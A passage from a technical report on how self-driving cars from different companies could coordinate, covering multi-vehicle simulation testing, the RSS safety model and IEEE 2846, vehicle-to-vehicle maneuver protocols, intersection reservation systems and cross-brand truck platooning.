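| Caution | Only by accident | Yes | One sees enough room to pass and the other doesn't |

If driving systems that differ only in their random training seed failed to coordinate, that would be a bad sign for cars from different companies, which have the same sources of disagreement and several more. Success between seeds would be much weaker evidence that those cars could coordinate. Hayler and colleagues found that programs written by different developers' models clashed, and so did programs that one model had written on separate occasions.

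Some differences between companies' driving systems could help their cars coordinate, because a bolder car tends to go while a more cautious one waits. A test of systems that differ only in their random training seeds would miss this effect, so it could make cross-company encounters look worse than they are.

### Putting several driving systems in one scene

Most simulated tests put a single driving system among cars that follow a script. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a problem this can miss. A car avoids an oncoming scripted car, but when the same driving system controls both cars, with the same starting points and destinations, each reacts to the other's reactions and they collide.

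Huai and colleagues built an earlier tool, DoppelTest, for such cases. It puts several copies of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the same simulated streets and searches for scenes in which they crash or break traffic rules. According to Cavaleri and colleagues, DoppelTest tends to find the same problems repeatedly because it rewards any violation, including one it has already found.

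Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, look specifically for standoffs. Their tool needs a definition that a computer can check, so it draws a diagram of who is waiting for whom:

1. Each car is a point.
2. The tool draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has stopped and the predicted paths of the two would have put them in the same place at the same time.
3. If the arrows form a closed loop, the cars are in a standoff.

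The definition separates standoffs from other jams. When a Waymo and a Cybercab stopped nose to nose in Austin that November, an arrow would have pointed from each car to the other, forming a loop. The 23 Waymos behind a van on Brannan Street would have formed a chain that ended at the van, with no loop. A Waymo waiting at a dark signal for an answer from remote staff isn't in a loop either, even if it blocks the whole intersection.

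STCLocker searches for standoffs by adjusting routes and starting times so that the cars reach the same patch of road together. It found about 188 standoff scenes, compared with about 59 for the better of two other methods, DoppelTest and random search. The driving systems were Roach, a single neural network, and OpenCDA, which has separate modules and lets cars communicate. These counts measure how well the tool searches. Because it is designed to create conflicts, they don't indicate how often either system would get stuck in ordinary traffic.

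Cavaleri and colleagues published their own tool, EVITA, in July 2026. It starts by running random scenes, then keeps and recombines the ones that best meet three aims: many interactions, many kinds of interaction, and few cars. An interaction is when a car changes its planned path because of another car, a traffic light or a sign. With fewer cars, an engineer can more easily work out what went wrong.

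The team ran EVITA and DoppelTest with Apollo on a simulated street in Sunnyvale, California, that has one intersection with traffic lights and another with stop signs. They sorted collisions by the part of the car hit, the relative speed and the angle.

| Tool | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| EVITA | 53 | 14 |
| DoppelTest | 30 | 4 |

The two tools produced a similar number of interactions, so EVITA's advantage probably comes from looking for variety. The difference in types matters more than the total, because 14 kinds of crash are more likely to have several causes than 50 crashes of the same kind. The results are less informative about Baidu's robotaxis, since the team used the version of Apollo that came with DoppelTest's published code.

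Cavaleri and colleagues present EVITA as a step towards testing cars from different manufacturers. They tested two driving systems, Apollo and a research planner called FrenetiX, but every car in a scene ran the same one. STCLocker did the same with Roach and OpenCDA. These tools can therefore catch failures like the honking in Waymo's San Francisco parking lot, but not a disagreement between two systems that each work well with their own copies.

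### What a cross-company test would need

No published test seems to have put two companies' driving systems in the same scene. Companies may have run such tests privately, but they would have needed access to a competitor's software or cars.

Part of the obstacle is technical. Apollo and FrenetiX each run in their own simulator, and Cavaleri and colleagues had to write converters to compare testing tools across the two. Commercial systems would be harder to combine because each is built for its own maps and arrangement of cameras, radar and lidar, which the simulator would have to reproduce for every car at once.

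*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that developers may need to coordinate on safety tests because their systems will meet, that commercial sensitivity could stop them, and that governments could help. An independent laboratory could run each system as a sealed program that receives sensor data and returns steering and speed. STCLocker's loop test would work there because it uses only the cars' positions and movements, not what either system intended.

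The test should include each system with its own copies, for comparison, and should try the two systems in both positions. The invented figures below show why:

| Car on the main road | Car on the side road | Failures per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Company A | 4 |
| Company B | Company B | 2 |
| Company A | Company B | 1 |
| Company B | Company A | 25 |

Averaged over both positions, the two systems fail 13 times per 1,000 when paired with each other and 3 times per 1,000 when paired with their own copies. A tester who tried only the combination in the third row would wrongly conclude that they fail less often with each other.

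Tests should count standoffs and emergency stops as failures, as well as crashes. They should focus on situations where vehicles compete for the same space, such as ties at four-way stops, streets with parked cars on both sides, and lanes that end, because ordinary driving would mostly dilute the result. Estimating the failure rate on real streets would also require counts of how often these encounters happen, which companies do not share.

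Testers need many runs to rule out rare failures. If 3,000 independent encounters pass without a standoff, the tester can be about 95% confident that standoffs occur in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. The number of pairings also grows quickly, from three with three companies to 45 with ten. With ten companies, each new software release would need a fresh test against the other nine companies' systems.

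Two companies could start with a much simpler test that requires no shared software. They could book a closed track, line a narrow lane with parked cars, and send in one car from each end, each with a safety driver on board. They wouldn't get through 3,000 encounters that way, but a standoff that happens every time would show up within a morning.

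## Shared safety assumptions: RSS and IEEE 2846

Developers could reduce the need to test every pair of driving systems by agreeing on what each car may assume about the others. Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published the best-known proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in 2017. RSS defines when two cars are dangerously close and what each must then do. In 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a voluntary standard, IEEE 2846, on what developers should assume about other road users' movements. Both deal mainly with avoiding crashes, so they may not keep two cars from blocking a street when there is no risk of a collision.

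### The five rules of RSS

Drivers have a legal duty to take reasonable care, but the law doesn't define this in metres or seconds. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to turn the duty into mathematics, starting from five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't pull recklessly into another car's path.
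3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where visibility is poor.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

The third rule means that drivers with priority may not force their way through. For example, if a car is stuck in the middle of an intersection, a driver who has a green light and enough room to stop must brake for it.

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It doesn't promise that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a highway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the rules to a contract, in which each road user follows them and may assume that the others do too. If everyone followed them, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this for one car following another, using a computer theorem prover.

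Hasuo also describes how a developer can add RSS to a driving policy that is too complex to verify:

1. The ordinary policy drives the car.
2. A monitor compares the distance to each nearby car with a minimum, both along the lane and across it. The situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, so two cars side by side in separate lanes are fine.
3. When the situation is about to become dangerous, a simpler controller takes over and carries out what RSS calls the proper response, which is usually to brake.
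4. Once the distance is safe again, the ordinary policy resumes.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule leads to a formula for how far one car must stay behind another:

*d* = *v_r* × *t* + *a* × *t*² / 2 + (*v_r* + *a* × *t*)² / (2 × *b_min*) − *v_f*² / (2 × *b_max*)

If *d* is negative, the minimum is zero. The symbols are:

- *v_r* and *v_f*, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- *t*, the rear car's response time
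- *a*, the most that the rear car might accelerate before it responds
- *b_min*, the least braking that the rear car must then apply
- *b_max*, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for from the front car

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at *b_max*, while the rear car keeps accelerating for *t* seconds and then brakes at only *b_min*. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers. The gap must be at least the difference between these two distances.

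For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b_min* = 4 m/s² and *b_max* = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If *b_min* is 6 m/s², the third term falls to 38.5 and the minimum distance to about 24 metres.

Other reasonable choices also change the answer considerably:

| Values used, at 20 metres per second | Minimum distance |
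|---|---|
| *t* = 0.5, *a* = 3, *b_min* = 4, *b_max* = 8 | 43 m |
| The same, but *b_min* = 6 | 24 m |
| The same as the first row, but *b_max* = 10 | 48 m |
| The same as the first row, but *t* = 0.8 | 55 m |
| *t* = 0.3, *a* = 2, *b_min* = 4, *b_max* = 8 | 34 m |

The last row uses example values that Hasuo cites. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting traffic, uses the 0.8-second response time on highways. Hasuo writes that the values depend on traffic law, regional custom and the vehicle. Two developers can therefore apply the same RSS formula correctly and get distances that differ by a factor of two.

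### Two developers' distances at a merge

The through lane normally has priority at a merge, but RSS lets a car without priority enter if it is ahead and the car behind can stop in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this exception crucial in dense traffic. Whether the car behind can stop in time depends on *b_min*.

Suppose Company A sets *b_min* at 4 and Company B sets it at 6, and each applies its own value to whichever car is behind. All cars travel at 20 metres per second, and a merging car would enter the through lane 30 metres ahead of the nearest car behind it.

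| Merging car | Through car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Company A | The merging car stays out |
| Company B | Company B | The merging car enters, and the through car carries on |
| Company A | Company B | The merging car stays out, although the through car would have accepted it |
| Company B | Company A | The merging car enters, and the through car finds it dangerously close |

In the last row, Company A's car can restore its minimum distance with a small correction, braking at 4 metres per second squared for a little over half a second, but the cars behind may have to brake too. A crash is less likely. If the merging car braked at 8 metres per second squared straight after entering, the through car would have to brake at about 5.2 to avoid one, which is well within a car's ability on a dry road.

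The companies could also disagree about blame, because the merge was safe by Company B's figures but reckless by Company A's. One proposed use of RSS is to settle who is liable for a crash, but here each company could cite it in its own defence.

Company A's cars would also have trouble merging. A 5-metre car that keeps its minimum distance in front and behind needs a gap of about 91 metres under Company A's values and 53 metres under Company B's. If the gaps in the through lane are 60 metres long, only Company B's cars can merge without another car making room.

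### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to assume

IEEE 2846 requires developers to consider a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might reasonably be expected to do, but it doesn't require RSS or any other particular model. Slides by IEEE (2022) on the near-final draft define "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A developer should therefore allow for a car ahead that brakes hard, but doesn't have to assume that every pedestrian on the pavement is about to leap into the road.

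The draft covered seven scenarios, and each came with limits on how the other road users move:

| Scenario | One of the limits a developer has to consider |
|---|---|
| Following another road user | How hard the one in front may brake |
| Driving beside others | How fast they may move sideways |
| Driving between a leader and a follower | How long the follower may take to react |
| Someone on foot or on a bicycle crossing the road | How fast they may move |
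| Meeting oncoming traffic away from a junction | How hard it may accelerate |
| Crossing an intersection with a clear view | How long others may take to react |
| Crossing an intersection with a blocked view | How hard a hidden road user may accelerate |

None of these scenarios is a merge, although they are meant to be combined into more complicated ones. The draft gives the limits as symbols, without numbers. For example, it states that the car in front won't brake harder than some maximum, which the developer has to choose.

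A companion review of 30 technical documents gives developers starting figures, but they vary widely. Pedestrian speeds range from an average of 1.5 metres per second at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across an intersection, which is about as fast as anyone has ever sprinted. Researchers can also derive limits from recorded traffic, as *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) did for four scenarios. Developers who use recordings from different cities may still get different limits.

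The standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and according to the IEEE working group's web page, it doesn't guarantee that the overall system is safe. The draft also set no pass mark for any scenario.

Rival companies wrote the standard together. According to a status report by IEEE (2022), Francesca Favarò of Waymo took over as chair from Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, with Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary. By May 2026, the group had eight voting companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox (IEEE, 2026). Favarò was interim chair, and Chris Becker of Zoox was secretary. Waymo and Zoox, two of the three companies in the October standoff in Austin, already run a standards group together. The third, Tesla, isn't a voting member, and neither is Mobileye.

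The group has since published IEEE 3321 (April 2025), which explains how to choose the relevant scenarios and find suitable values but leaves the final choice to developers. It has also prepared an amendment, IEEE 2846a, which adds scenarios and types of road user. The approved draft was on sale by May 2026, and the group expected to issue the formal version that summer. Regulators sometimes attend as observers, but the May report names none that has adopted the standard.

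Another 2022 standard, ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, sets out a process for finding hazardous situations on limited-access highways, turning them into tests and judging the results. ISO still lists this first edition as current. The standard complements IEEE 2846, which helps developers decide what a driving system should expect, by helping them check how the finished system copes. One example it gives of a test objective is preventing any accident that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. However, different models of such a driver can give different results. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025) cites a comparison in which one widely used model reacted later than real drivers and another reacted earlier. ISO 34502 also excludes traffic flow, so a car that meets every test objective could still hold up traffic.

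### Who goes first when both cars may go

RSS covers right of way, but the road determines which route has priority. If one route has priority, a car on the other must remain able to stop before the routes cross. If neither has priority, both cars must be able to stop, and if they get too close, both must brake.

Consider two cars that have stopped at the same moment at a crossroads where neither has priority. The four outcomes of the go-or-wait game come out like this:

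| Outcome | Under RSS |
|---|---|
| The left car goes and the right car waits | Allowed |
| The right car goes and the left car waits | Allowed |
| Both wait | Allowed |
| Both go | Both must brake |

A safety limit rules out a collision, but a priority rule also has to determine which car goes first so that they don't both wait. One fleet could always yield to the car on the right and another to the car on the left, and both could comply with RSS in every encounter. When cars from the two fleets met, both would wait, or both would start and then brake.

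RSS can still make coordination easier. If each car could rely on the other to brake in time, the payoff when both go might rise from −10 to −1, because the result would be only a brief jolt. Each car would then go half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Exactly one would go in 50% of tries instead of 32%, and the average payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1. A priority rule would do better still, with a payoff of at least 2 for each car. The benefit from RSS depends on both developers trusting the shared safety limit enough to have their cars go more often.

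RSS helps less on a narrow street. When two cars approach head-on in the same lane, both must brake to a stop. If they end up too close, each may stay where it is or back up, but neither may move forward. With the values from the first example and equal braking, "too close" means less than about 1.3 metres apart. RSS requires a car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder than the other, which would have applied to the Waymo that met a Cybercab in Austin that November. But once both cars have stopped, RSS doesn't determine which should reverse.

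IEEE 2846 also relies on traffic law to determine who has priority at intersections. The draft added that other road users may break the rules or give up their turn. A sensible developer plans for both, but if two cars each expect that the other might go out of turn, both may hold back.

The standard also covers only half of a convention, because it deals with what each driver expects of the others but not with what each does in return. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that IEEE 2846 covers what other road users may do, and proposes also specifying what they may expect from the automated car. For example, Waymo might assume that a Zoox never accelerates at more than 3 metres per second squared. That assumption places no duty on Zoox, which may not know that Waymo has made it. RSS is closer to a convention because it imposes the same duties on every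 car. However, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes that a developer controls only its own vehicles.

### Caution, free parameters and mutual waiting

Critics argue that RSS can make cars too cautious. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that changing and uncertain road conditions make it hard to guarantee safety while leaving a car enough freedom to drive. On ice, for example, the rear car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, while the front car, on a gritted patch, still brakes at 8. With the other values from the first example, the minimum distance at 20 metres per second becomes 101 metres. A car that can't measure its grip has to keep that distance whenever there might be ice, or accept some risk. Hasuo, who broadly favours RSS, also accepts that its rules can sacrifice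 comfort and progress.

Mobileye's researchers had anticipated this objection. In their 2017 paper, they rejected the idea that a careful driver should change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody else has to react, because such a car would block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) treats this as a sixth rule, that a driver shouldn't wait forever for a perfect gap. In *Vision Zero* (2019), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua aim to keep cars out of dangerous situations without slowing all traffic down. Other standards are more cautious. A rule in ISO 39003, quoted by Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, allows drivers to change lanes only if there is an empty slot.

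The sixth rule of RSS comes closest to addressing standoffs, but "not forever" doesn't specify how long a car should wait. Two cars that give up waiting at the same moment will both start and then both brake.

A second objection is that RSS does not set the values in its formula. A developer can make RSS strict or lenient without breaking any of its rules, so a claim that a car complies means little unless the developer also publishes the values it used. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that the choice matters and argue that regulators should make it. IEEE's slides from January 2022 listed only two such figures in regulation. A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping counted braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule let developers assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Neither figure would have resolved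 the disagreement at the merge, where the two companies differed over *b_min*.

SafeCast instead estimates limits such as maximum braking from how the surrounding vehicles have been moving, partly to avoid excessive caution. This should produce more realistic distances, but it could make the disagreement harder to predict, because two cars that have tracked different traffic could reach the same merge with different limits.

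The most serious objection to RSS for cars that share a street is that they could all wait for each other. The proof that RSS prevents collisions also holds if no car ever moves. Supporters can fairly reply that RSS was designed as a safety check, and that the ordinary driving policy should decide when to go. That is a good reason to keep RSS, but developers still lack a shared priority rule. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, likewise argue that good driving includes being considerate where safety isn't at stake.

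*eRSS-RAMP* (2024) gives separate definitions of a safe merge for neighbouring vehicles that cooperate and those that don't. This lets a car merge more readily when a neighbour makes room, but the car must first work out whether that neighbour is cooperating. If two cars each judge the other to be uncooperative, both will probably hold back.

Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, go further and add a priority rule. They point out that RSS doesn't guarantee that cars make progress, and propose a procedure that every car follows at each step:

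1. The car chooses the move it would like to make.
2. It works out its place in the order. A car further ahead on the same road comes first, and cars that are level rank equally.
3. If its planned lane change conflicts with another car's move, it sends a request, which works as a bid for priority.
4. The cars compare how many tokens each holds to decide which may go ahead. The other has to choose a different move.

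A simple way to use tokens would be to give a car one each time it loses, so that it can't keep losing indefinitely. Cai and colleagues prove that their procedure prevents collisions in all traffic conditions and that every car makes progress when traffic is light. The proof covers simulated cars of a single type on a grid of roads with traffic lights at every intersection. It also assumes that every car follows the procedure and knows its neighbours' intended moves and token counts, which a Waymo can't learn just by watching a Zoox.

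## Messages and signals between vehicles

The procedure that Cai and colleagues proved safe requires each car to know its neighbours' intended moves, which cars could send each other by radio. A message could also settle the go-or-wait game. If one car announces that it will wait and the other receives the message in time, the second car can go. Engineers have published protocols for such exchanges and tested them in simulation, and European truck makers have used one on a public road. Robotaxis still rely mainly on their own sensors.

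### Four classes of cooperation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the usual terms in a document known as J3216. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) covers messages between vehicles, road equipment and even pedestrians who carry a suitable device. It divides cooperation into four classes:

| Class | What the sender provides | Example at a merge |
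|---|---|---|
| A. Status-sharing | Its present position and speed | The through car broadcasts its speed |
| B. Intent-sharing | What it plans to do next | The through car broadcasts its path for the next few seconds |
| C. Agreement-seeking | A proposal that others can accept or refuse | The merging car asks the through car to make room |
| D. Prescriptive | An instruction to follow | A roadside unit tells both cars which goes first |

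Status messages are most useful where sensors can't see. Connected Automated Driving's *Status-sharing cooperation* gives the example of a roadside device that warns nearby cars of a pedestrian approaching a crosswalk. Status messages would probably have added little in the October standoff in Austin, where the cars were a few metres apart. Intent messages give a driving system more information, but if two cars both broadcast a plan to wait, they still need an agreement, an instruction or a shared rule for conflicting plans to get moving.

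### One merge, message by message

SAE's standard for reaching such agreements is J3186. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) is the first edition, and in June 2026 the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed SAE's 2023 text as current. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, built a working version in simulation, following SAE's principles and those of its European counterpart. The team, from a Spanish university and Toyota, tested lane changes, but the same logic applies to a merge. Suppose that car A is in a lane that ends and car B is just behind it in the through lane:

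1. Both cars broadcast their planned paths at least once a second.
2. Car A predicts that it can't merge unless B slows down. It sends a request every tenth of a second, which identifies both cars and the manoeuvre and gives the intended start and finish times.
3. If B accepts, it sends a response every tenth of a second. If it refuses, it simply broadcasts its next ordinary message, and A treats this as a refusal. After half a second without an answer, A gives up.
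4. Car A confirms the agreement. B brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second, then holds its speed and reports that it is carrying out its part.
5. Car A merges once the gap is big enough and the move is still safe.
6. Both cars return to broadcasting their plans. If the merge hasn't happened within three seconds of the intended finish, the agreement lapses.

This delays B only slightly. Five seconds after B starts to brake, it is 9 metres further back than it would have been and travelling 2 metres per second slower.

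Radio messages can get lost, so the cars never quite reach the common knowledge that Lewis's definition requires. B can't confirm that A received its response, A can't confirm that B received the confirmation, and no number of further acknowledgements would remove the uncertainty. Repeating the messages makes the uncertainty very small. If one message in ten is lost at random, five requests sent in half a second will all fail only once in 100,000 attempts. The remaining risk is mostly delay, because A has to detect a real gap before it moves.

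Traffic can also change after the cars agree. The SAE standard only outlines cancellation and leaves developers to decide when and how a car should cancel. In *When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026), the requesting car cancels as soon as it no longer has a reason to change lanes. The other car abandons its planned braking and must reply within a tenth of a second. In simulation, this halved the average time that cars spent in agreements that did not lead to a lane change. Two developers could still choose different tests for cancelling, so one company's cars might often slow down for lane changes that the other company's cars then cancel.

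A car changing lanes can ask vehicles other than the one directly behind the gap to cooperate. When Molina-Masegosa and colleagues let a car try up to four vehicles in the next lane, 20–30% of the agreements were with the second one back. A robotaxi could perhaps do this when the nearest car has no radio, although that car would still have to leave the gap open.

### Offers, costs and priority

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is preparing its own version. ETSI's *Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024) is a preliminary study, and the standard was still in progress in June 2026. In this scheme, a car can offer help as well as request it. The through car might broadcast an alternative path that it would take if asked, and the merging car could then plan a request to fit that path.

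Local traffic law determines priority. If two planned paths conflict, the car with lower priority has to change its plan, though the other may choose to help. When two cars have an equal right to move into the same gap, ETSI gives the gap to the car that broadcasts its plan first. This rule is a convention in Lewis's sense, and it avoids conflicts between driving systems that time arrival differently. Two cars can still each broadcast a plan before receiving the other's. The car with the lower identification number could then go first, if both developers had programmed that rule.

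Each path can carry a "cooperation cost" from −1, the best the car could hope for with everyone's help, to 1, the most it would put up with to help someone else. ETSI doesn't fix a formula, so suppose that developers use a straight line between the two ends:

cost = −1 + 2 × (seconds lost ÷ most seconds the car would accept losing)

If making room delays a car by 3 seconds and its developer has set the maximum at 4 seconds, the car reports a cost of 0.5. With a maximum of 12 seconds, it reports −0.5 for the same delay. ETSI acknowledges that manufacturers' figures won't match and treats them as a rough guide. Developers also have a reason to exaggerate, because a car that always reports a high cost will rarely have to make room.

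Messages don't remove disagreements about safe distances either. In one of ETSI's examples, the merging car accepts being less than a second from a collision, while the through car requires more than a second. If the conflict persists, both cars have to fall back on a safe response, typically slowing down. But if they slow equally, they remain side by side, as two cars without radio do when both yield at a merge.

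ETSI's examples of agreements between cars include lane changes, merges, intersections and roundabouts, but not two cars meeting head-on where parked vehicles leave room for only one. A request could probably cover that case, since one car can send the path it wants to take and the other can work out from this that it must reverse. But the two cars' message formats would need to match. ETSI's study describes a manoeuvre only by its path, whereas SAE also allows it to be described as a box on the road or a space between specified vehicles. ETSI says that both organisations will try to harmonise their work.

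### How much it helps to know the other car's plan

An earlier paper, *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025), measured the value of shared plans on a simulated six-lane highway. It compared simulations in which each car knew its neighbours' plans with simulations in which each car assumed its neighbours would keep their current speed. Cars negotiated lane changes in both.

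| Vehicles per km of lane | What a car knows | Successful agreements per vehicle per hour | Failed agreements per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Current speeds | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 15 | Plans | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 25 | Current speeds | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 25 | Plans | 6.2 | 1.6 |

In lighter traffic, the success rate rose from 57% to 85%. In denser traffic, the paper reports a rise from 41% to 79%, but the counts in its table give a starting rate of about 50%. Most of the benefit came from avoiding agreements that would have failed, each of which could have made a car slow down unnecessarily.

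The comparison favours radio. Its baseline was a rule that everyone will keep the same speed, and a modern driving system predicts traffic much better than that. The shared plans were nearly perfect because the researchers calculated them with the simulator's own driving rules. Every vehicle also had a radio. The simulation allowed only one agreement at a time within 500 metres, a stretch that holds about 38 vehicles going the same way in the denser traffic, so it didn't test what happens when several cars try to move into the same gap.

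### Reserving a place in the intersection

A computer could decide when each car crosses an intersection. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, specified and simulated a system in which cars book their crossings in advance.

No car may enter the intersection without a reservation. To request one, an approaching car sends its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake. The intersection's computer divides the crossing into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's journey over them. If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moments, the computer reserves them and sends a confirmation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another.

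A computer would control when each car goes, like a traffic light with a separate signal for every car. Developers would have to agree on the message format but not on a rule for who goes first. A Waymo wouldn't need to predict a Zoox's movements or have access to the rule the computer uses to choose between them.

In simulations with three lanes in each direction and only automated cars, the average delay never exceeded about 0.35 seconds when the computer served reservation requests in the order they arrived. A version that made every car stop first, like a stop sign, added about 3 seconds in light traffic and more as traffic grew. Reservations could cut delay by a factor of about 100 compared with traffic lights.

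The size of the tiles affects how well traffic flows. In an early version, the whole intersection was one tile and cars couldn't accelerate while crossing. A 5-metre car crossing a 12-metre intersection occupies the tile for about 0.7 seconds at 25 metres per second, but for 3.4 seconds at 5 metres per second. A car that slowed down while waiting for a reservation therefore made the next car slow down too, and in heavy traffic this eventually brought the simulated intersection to a halt. Dividing the intersection into four tiles solved the problem at the traffic levels tested.

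Dresner and Stone also designed their system to handle lost messages. A car treats its request as lost until it gets an answer, while the computer treats every confirmation as received and keeps those tiles free. A lost message wastes some space but doesn't put two cars in the same place. Breakdowns are harder to handle. When a car crashed in the intersection, dozens of others could be involved, but a quick warning from the computer reduced the average to one or two.

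Human drivers can't reserve tiles of the intersection, so a version for mixed traffic keeps traffic lights for them and lets automated cars with reservations cross on red. When half the cars had human drivers, those drivers waited no longer than at ordinary lights. For traffic with only 5% human drivers, the designers switched to lights that turn green for one lane at a time. This greatly reduced the average delay, but in lighter traffic the human drivers waited longer than at ordinary lights.

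Serving automated cars first come, first served can cause longer delays than traffic lights where a saturated main road meets a local street. The system also needs working equipment at every intersection. In a power cut like San Francisco's, cars that need a reservation to enter would all have to stop, unless their developers had also agreed on what to do when the computer stops responding.

### Trucks from seven manufacturers

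Rival manufacturers have already agreed on a driving protocol for truck platoons, in which several trucks follow one another under partly automated control and exchange messages so that those behind can react early when the leader brakes. European truck makers had earlier shown that platooning was feasible, for example in a 2016 demonstration, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Platooning becomes a reality in Europe*. The ENSEMBLE project, which began in 2018 with 20 million euros of European Union support, set out to make platooning work between trucks of different brands.

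On 23 September 2021, seven trucks drove as one platoon in real traffic near Barcelona. They came from DAF, Daimler, Iveco, MAN, Renault, Scania and Volvo, according to ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership. Trucklocator's *IVECO Takes Further Step Towards Connected & Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that the makers had agreed on a secure communication protocol meant to ensure that each truck reacted correctly in every traffic situation. Seven brands form 21 possible pairs, so a common protocol avoided the need for many separate agreements.

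The project specified two kinds of platooning. The seven trucks used the support function. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final report on the EU's research portal, this function keeps a driver in every truck and fits existing law. The autonomous function has a driver only in the leading truck, and European laws on following distances and driving hours didn't allow it.

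The commercial case was weak. The support function keeps trucks at least 1.5 seconds apart, or about 33 metres at 80 km/h, which is not much closer than trucks already drive, so it saved no fuel. It could make roads safer, but according to CORDIS, only the autonomous function offers fleet owners a direct business case, mainly because it needs fewer drivers. The project ended in March 2022 with seven demonstrator trucks and a protocol it considered ready for standardisation. It had contributed a proposed annex to an ETSI standard but had no product on sale.

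ENSEMBLE shows that competitors can agree on messages when they have some outside funding and work on the same specification. Robotaxi companies would find it harder to agree on priority, because at a narrow gap one company's passengers have to wait for the other's, while trucks in a platoon simply follow the one in front and none loses a turn.

At highway entries, drivers outside the platoon merged between its trucks, so the system widened the gap whenever it detected a merging vehicle. The final report advises operators to avoid long platoons near entries or to leave more space there.

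### Why robotaxis rely on their own sensors

Two cars can exchange radio messages only if both carry compatible equipment. If 10% of cars have it and cars meet at random, both cars will have it in 1% of encounters. At 50%, both will have it in 25%. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) expect cars with different levels of automation to share roads for decades. They note that negotiation may not always be feasible in this mixed traffic, although connected cars can still share their status and plans.

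This objection is weaker for robotaxis that meet each other. If Waymo and Zoox both fitted radios to their whole fleets, their cars could exchange messages in every encounter from the first day, however few human drivers had radios. But those encounters are a small share of each company's driving, and the companies must handle the rest without messages. J3216 itself makes clear that automated driving doesn't need cooperation to be safe.

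The radios have to be compatible as well. ETSI designed its service to work over either of two short-range technologies, one based on Wi-Fi and the other on mobile-phone standards. A car with only one of them can't receive messages sent with the other. ENSEMBLE's trucks used the Wi-Fi type. In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission chose the mobile-phone type and cut the radio band set aside for vehicles from 75 megahertz to 30. The smaller band leaves less room for the longer, more frequent messages that negotiation requires.

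Cars can sign their messages digitally, and *Mode 0* (2026), a paper on vehicle safety communication, cites IEEE security standards revised in 2025 and 2026. A valid signature shows that an authorised device sent the message, but the content may still be wrong. ETSI warns that a small position error can make a car appear to be in the wrong lane. A cautious developer would therefore have the car check every message against its own sensors, which makes messages less useful where the sensors can't see.

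A sender may also gain from a false message. Dresner and Stone's system lets ambulances mark their requests as urgent, and they point out that something would need to stop ordinary cars from using the same mark to jump the queue. A robotaxi company would be unlikely to risk its permit to save a few seconds, but private owners might modify their cars to do this.

Liability is unsettled too. If a Zoox accepts a request to make room, brakes, and gets hit from behind, or if it speeds up just as a Waymo pulls into the agreed gap, each company could blame the other's message. The messages would at least leave a record of who agreed to what. In Germany, drivers may rely on someone else giving up priority only after reaching an understanding with them, and an accepted request might count as one.

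Sharing data within one fleet is much simpler, because the company controls both ends and can send the data through its own servers, as Waymo did when it notified its cars about a blacked-out region. Two companies could also connect their servers, without fitting a radio to any car. A delay of a second or two would be too long for a freeway merge, but short enough for two cars that have already been nose to nose for a minute. Unless a regulator required more, the companies would only need to exchange the cars' positions and agree on which one backs up.

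### Lights and sounds

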